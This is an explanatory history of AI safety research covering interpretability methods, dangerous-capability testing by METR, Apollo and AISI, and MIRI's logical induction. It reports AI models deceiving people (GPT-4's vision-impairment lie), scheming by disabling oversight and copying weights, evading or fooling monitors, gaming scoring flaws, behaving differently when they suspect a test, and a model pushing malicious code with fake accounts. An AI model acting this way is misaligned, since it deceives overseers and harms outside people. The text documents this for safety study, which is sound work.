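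Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said they wanted to pursue their own ideas about building powerful models safely, instead of arguing for them inside someone else's company. Anthropic made interpretability one of its main lines of research and gave Olah's team full access to language models that outsiders could only query. The company also has commercial reasons to study interpretability. Amodei, its chief executive, points out that the law bars opaque models from some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

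The researchers changed employers twice and took the programme with them. OpenAI kept some interpretability research going after they left, but the circuits work continued at Anthropic.

### When features outnumber neurons

*Zoom In* also described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so its role could not be summed up in a word or two. The signal from a separate car detector seemed to spread into several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The team explained this as superposition, meaning that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons.

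Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can assign them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing any negative total with zero. If only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5, which become zero, so all three are correct. If B and C are both present, the neurons hold (−1, 0), and B and C each read as 0.5, half their true strength. This error does little harm if B and C rarely occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the second neuron will struggle to say what it represents, because B raises its value, C lowers it and A has no effect.

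In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard trained very small networks and found that some could represent more features than they had neurons. A network with two neurons represented only the two most important of five features when the features were common, but represented all five, arranged in a pentagon, when they were rare.

If superposition is the problem, researchers have to recover the features before they can study circuits. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by a strength of zero or more. It has many more directions to choose from than the activation has numbers. Training minimises

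‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstructed activation, the first term is its squared error, each f is the strength of one feature, and every direction has length 1. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many features at once. The number λ sets how expensive.

For example, take x = (3, 4), λ = 1, and three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct x perfectly by using the first two at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7, or by using only the third at strength 5, for a penalty of 5. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with one feature. But reducing the strength to 4.5 gives an even lower total of 4.75, because it adds a squared error of only 0.25. This form of penalty therefore makes autoencoders understate how strongly features are present. The formula also doesn't require a feature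 to make sense to a person, so researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

The principle dates back to at least 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2023, two groups applied it to superposition in language models. A loose team with members from the nonprofits EleutherAI and Apollo Research and from the University of Bristol published first, using small open models. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much longer study of a one-layer model, about three weeks later. Small groups could work on the idea, but applying it to a frontier model required a large company.

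In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers set it to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations.

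The remaining variation was unexplained. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. A few weeks later OpenAI published a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind soon released hundreds of autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

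### A parallel field, and its complaint

By then two groups of researchers were studying the insides of language models, and they had read little of each other's work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how a separate "mechanistic" community formed alongside the older one in NLP, and distinguishes four meanings of the word. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a claim about causes, while in the broad technical sense any study of a model's internals qualifies. The word can also refer to the cultural movement, or to all interpretability research. A probe is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it meets the narrow one only if someone also shows that the model uses what the probe found.

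According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many NLP researchers complained that the newer mechanistic researchers were "rediscovering" methods that the older community already used and had refined. The newcomers replied that their detailed explanations went deeper. Critics could point to probing, which is much older than the mechanistic movement but which people now often count as a mechanistic method. They could also point to a Carnegie Mellon group that was turning word representations into sparse, more interpretable ones in 2015. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues replaced internal states to find the causes of a language model's gender bias, two years before similar experiments became popular among mechanistic researchers.

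In 2022 Redwood Research, the nonprofit that had tried adversarial training on stories, published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a final group copies the remaining name. Redwood then tested the explanation by disabling parts of the model. The explanation was unusually complete, but it took a great deal of work to produce for one simple behaviour in a small model. Redwood moved on during 2023, mostly to research on how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developers.

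EleutherAI, another nonprofit, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and trained open models for others to study. Its Pythia collection (2023) contains 16 models, with 154 snapshots of each at different stages of training, so researchers can watch a feature or circuit develop. Apollo Research, a nonprofit founded in London in 2023, worked on both interpretability and tests for deceptive behaviour. By mid-2025 several of its interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, had moved to Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to develop and sell interpretability tools. Anthropic was one of Goodfire's investors.

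The division has since narrowed, and few lines of safety research have spread across so many kinds of institution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo, EleutherAI and FAR.AI, as well as from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, and Bau is one of them.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

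Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful for anything that people outside interpretability would care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on a test in which classifiers had to recognise when a user wanted to do something harmful, even if the request contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The researchers expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

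An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature failed to fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information.

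The autoencoders did help uncover formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, that a classifier could have relied on instead of harmful content. The team corrected these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

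One task can't settle whether a method is useful, and Smith and colleagues said their result alone would not have made them change direction. They were worried because several other groups had also obtained negative results and convincing successes were scarce after so much investment. They cut back their research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering, which the team now calls "one bet among several". The team recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. It regretted spending so long improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would let them do.

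Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

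### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still reported new work on sparse autoencoders in June, but the company's most useful recent tool replaces numbered features with ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the results of the older tools "don't speak for themselves".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of sparse autoencoders, was one of three lead authors.

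The two copies initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text the original model was reading. This explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the main training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. They stay readable because of the initial training and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

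To check that the descriptions correspond to something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead. This is good evidence of a causal connection, though the connection is fairly imprecise.

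The tool has also been useful in audits before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before any Russian appeared, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In other cases the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers can't check such a finding directly, but they showed that these indications were more common in tests than in real conversations and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

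The descriptions also include made-up details. When a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring words. They therefore use the tool to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means.

### Success or retreat?

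In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would give more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. The team changed direction partly because full explanation had proved difficult and partly because it faced more urgent demands. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is becoming riskier. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs people who can investigate why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new text-producing tools on its deployed models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

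Two of the field's leading company teams have stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, after a great deal of work on it. This is a retreat from the ambition of *Zoom In*. Yet the same researchers now help decide whether a model is ready for release, which nobody would have asked of them in 2018. Research into what happens inside a network has lasted and is now used in practice, but sparse autoencoders have already lost standing after only a few years of use on language models.

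Probing has done better. Ten years after Alain and Bengio described it, researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits use linear probes, and the limits of these probes are well understood. They take little compute because they reuse calculations the model already makes. Google DeepMind recommends them as a first line of monitoring and cites work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues on detecting misuse of frontier models. Cunningham was also the first author of the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders from EleutherAI and Apollo.

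A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new emphasis on quick results, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Google DeepMind answers that long-term research usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers can easily fool themselves without regular tests. Its work on autoencoders supports this argument, because the team learned more from a practical test than from months of improving the usual scores. Olah's early work makes the argument less persuasive, because it trained people whose skills are now in demand even though it had no obvious use in safety when Google and OpenAI paid for it.

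Goodfire is still pursuing the original ambition. Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, believes the team misread its evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returns to the car signal that seemed hidden among the dog neurons and reports that no later part of the network recovers it. He has never seen another published example. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, which had looked too mixed to understand, were easy to interpret. From early checks on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, his group estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

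If Cammarata is right, researchers working on sparse autoencoders spent much of their effort trying to untangle networks that were not badly tangled, and Bau's 2017 finding about individual neurons deserved more attention. His essay is informal, though, and he says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could check this on their own models.

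## Who built the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities?

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started an evaluations team in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded a year earlier. The team, ARC Evals, wanted to know whether a language model could survive on its own, which would require it to copy itself to rented computers, earn money to pay for them, and stop its developers from switching it off. No model at the time came close to doing this, so most people in the field thought a test for it was premature.

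OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. ARC's researchers put the model in a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. They then gave it individual tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server or tricking a particular person into giving up a password. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. With a researcher's help, it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should invent an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment.

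ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). But ARC did not have the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills, and it did not retrain the model for these tasks, which a determined criminal might do. The result was therefore weak evidence about the released model. The test mattered more as a precedent, because a nonprofit had examined a frontier model before its release and OpenAI had published the outcome.

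ARC Evals left its parent in December 2023 and became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

### What METR may see and publish

METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a lot of free access to their models. Its money comes from donors, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* once described METR as open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, but METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs. It can afford to refuse them because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

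METR has also gained more access and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model and requires them to refer to it by a codename.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents already working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could, but could not make it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. The shift from testing new products to studying internal use followed METR's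 January 2025 argument that a model can be dangerous before its public release, so a test just before release may come too late.

Some of METR's work required access inside an AI company. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A real model would have to do much of that planning in text the company can read.

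Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. In the 2026 pilot, the four companies could not block the joint report, but they could redact private information about themselves, or withdraw at any point without METR disclosing that they had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

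In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six METR employees and gave them access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the six employees' conclusions. It can still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, METR published a review begun under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing.

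METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR had to leave out. In an accompanying paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

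In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is hard to dispute. Still, METR later disagreed publicly with Anthropic about a threshold that matters to the company, though outsiders can't examine the evidence to decide who is right.

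### Measuring ability in hours

METR's best-known method measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The length is the time a skilled person would need, which has little to do with how long the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

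p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so log₂(2 ÷ 8) is −2 and the exponent is 1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32, p is 1 ÷ 4.32, or about 23%. The model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 36 seconds. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to complete two-hour tasks.

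To find h and β, METR runs a model several times on each task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve to the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues did this with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, took people a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The team timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had tried.

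GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes. On average the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4 times a year. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate. Ordinary benchmarks can't show such a long trend, because a test that GPT-2 could begin to pass would be trivial for o3.

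Kwa and colleagues also tested models on some real tasks from METR's own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An hour on METR's scale is therefore the work a capable newcomer can do in an hour. Success is also less random than the formula suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

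Philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by the model's 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete only about 6% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes, roughly a third of its 50% horizon. METR has usually measured a wider gap between the two horizons. Ord's curve is easier to explain, but it seems to underestimate how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

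### Running out of long tasks

The tasks were soon becoming too easy for the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But people had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31. Measured on the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

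Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but treats the new estimate cautiously because there were so few very long tasks. METR's uncertainty range for the best public model that winter ran from 5 to 61 hours, and the 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

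Some apparent successes also come from cheating. When METR reviewed apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, often because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR therefore has people check suspicious runs, which takes time. Even legitimate successes may overstate a model's ability. In follow-up work, METR found that models' results drop substantially when reviewers assess the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

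Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, raised a more technical objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using a more flexible curve, they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily again. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. METR's revised estimates rise from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in late 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so much of that rise was in the range where difficulty hardly changes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing horizons with graphs that show how well the measure works.

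These criticisms make any single number harder to interpret, but none of them is evidence that progress was slow. The numbers are least certain for the newest models, which people most want to know about.

### Benchmarks, thresholds and scheming

University researchers had been testing language models for years, though mostly not for dangerous abilities. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, and several colleagues published MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2022 Stanford's HELM project gave 30 models the same tests and scored them for accuracy and for problems such as bias and toxicity. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on fewer than a fifth of the project's core scenarios, so it was often impossible to compare models.

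These tests made measurement more systematic, but a model can answer questions about network security without being able to break into a network. METR borrowed more directly from psychometrics, the study of measuring human abilities, which also uses logistic curves to relate a person's skill to a question's difficulty. METR publishes much of its data and analysis code, so academics such as Nguyen and Fithian can check its statistics without a company's permission.

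Companies tied decisions about their models to test results. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed testing whether a model could do serious harm and whether it was inclined to, and using the results to decide how to train, release and secure it. That September Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability, required tests at regular intervals during training, and committed the company to pause if a model reached the next level before suitable safeguards were ready. ARC Evals published its own case for such policies a week later.

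OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Mądry, whose MIT group had developed the standard form of adversarial training, led the team responsible for it. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained critical. By February 2025, eight companies had published such policies, according to METR.

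A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for two of the main dangers, automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, since the early ones were guesses. But whether a model passes a test then depends partly on who sets the threshold, which is why METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its early warning threshold matters.

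The nonprofit Apollo Research tested AI models for deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and let them discover, for instance in a memo, that their developers planned to replace them with a model that had different aims. Five of the six models schemed in at least one of the tests. Some disabled oversight or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. When questioned, OpenAI's o1 often kept lying about what it had done. Apollo designed these situations to give the models a reason and an opportunity to scheme, so the results show what the models could do, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. Companies still took the tests seriously. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed so readily, and Anthropic published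 the advice along with the model's other test results.

### What governments could add

The British government created a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tested more than 30 frontier systems within about two years.

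One of AISI's most useful contributions is Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations that it released in 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Other groups can then run the same test on another model without rebuilding everything. METR had written its own system, Vivaria, in 2023, but switched to Inspect for its revised time horizons. For two of the five models it compared on both systems, scores were significantly higher on Vivaria, which shows that the testing software can affect the result. AISI released more of its testing software in June 2026.

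Governments also have knowledge that no nonprofit can obtain. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models on questions about nuclear weapons. An outside group could collect a model's answers but could not lawfully compare them with classified information.

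Companies still gave access to their models mostly voluntarily. The American counterpart of AISI, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test major new models before and after release. That year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and allows the European Commission to demand access in some circumstances, but the companies still do most of the testing.

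Cooperation has still produced results. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of request. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

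AISI's cyber tests in 2026 also showed that testing can be dangerous. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests, and has strengthened its security and monitoring.

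### When the model suspects a test

Testing for dangerous abilities spread quickly, from one small nonprofit team in 2022 to companies, governments and other nonprofits within about two years. People outside research now rely on it too. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president described the organisation's findings to a subcommittee. But the work is only about four years old, and its standing depends on a problem that was barely visible at the start, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

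In March 2025 Apollo reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often noticed when its behaviour was being tested. By the end of 2026 such suspicion was nearly constant in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

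Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of cases and underestimate the real rate by a factor of 25. Mythos 5.2 may not behave this way, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers with interpretability tools judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company published little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In an earlier experiment,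 Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, and some misbehaviour appeared. This suggests one way to measure the effect.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's cyber incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believed nothing was real. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5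 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill, whatever it thought it was doing. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test could do badly on purpose, but testers can offer it incentives, train it on the task or look for signs of deliberate failure in its reasoning. Good behaviour in an alignment test is now much weaker evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on companies' published alignment tests. She argues that no settled methods yet exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so it is too early to expect outside evaluators to verify safety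 the way auditors verify accounts.

Evaluators have responded by also studying real incidents. METR examined how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and in July 2026 it set out what access outsiders would need to investigate such incidents properly. Mythos 5 put pressure on a real software maintainer, and this is in some ways better evidence about the model than a planned test would have been, but nobody can responsibly set up more incidents like it to gather evidence.

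## What happened to early safety research that faded or was absorbed?

Adversarial robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities all survived, but that proves little about the institutions behind them unless we also look at the other work they backed. Similar institutions, often with the same donors, also supported a mathematical theory of reasoning, an Oxford institute studying humanity's future, and several methods for teaching machines what people want. Some of this work faded and some moved elsewhere. One method became so common that few of its users think of it as safety research.

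### MIRI and the mathematics of reasoning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, first tried to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), the institute spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in the risks of AI, and made mathematical research its main focus only in 2013. A later fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) dates its technical research from 2000 to about 2022, which overstates how long that research was its main focus.

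In the research they called agent foundations, MIRI researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, whatever kind of program did the reasoning. Their best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory can't handle. Any true statement about the digits of π follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit can't meet that requirement.

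*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a stock market to describe how a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

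Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. As far as anyone can tell, one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for every digit collects 30 cents per share and pays out an average of 10, and the total profit grows without limit. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends the argument to every pattern that a fast program could find, since a trader could exploit any such pattern the prices missed.

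The team wrote an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But it wastes computing power, and most of the guarantees apply only after an unspecified and possibly enormous amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Ten years later the theorems still hold, but they have had little influence on how people build AI.

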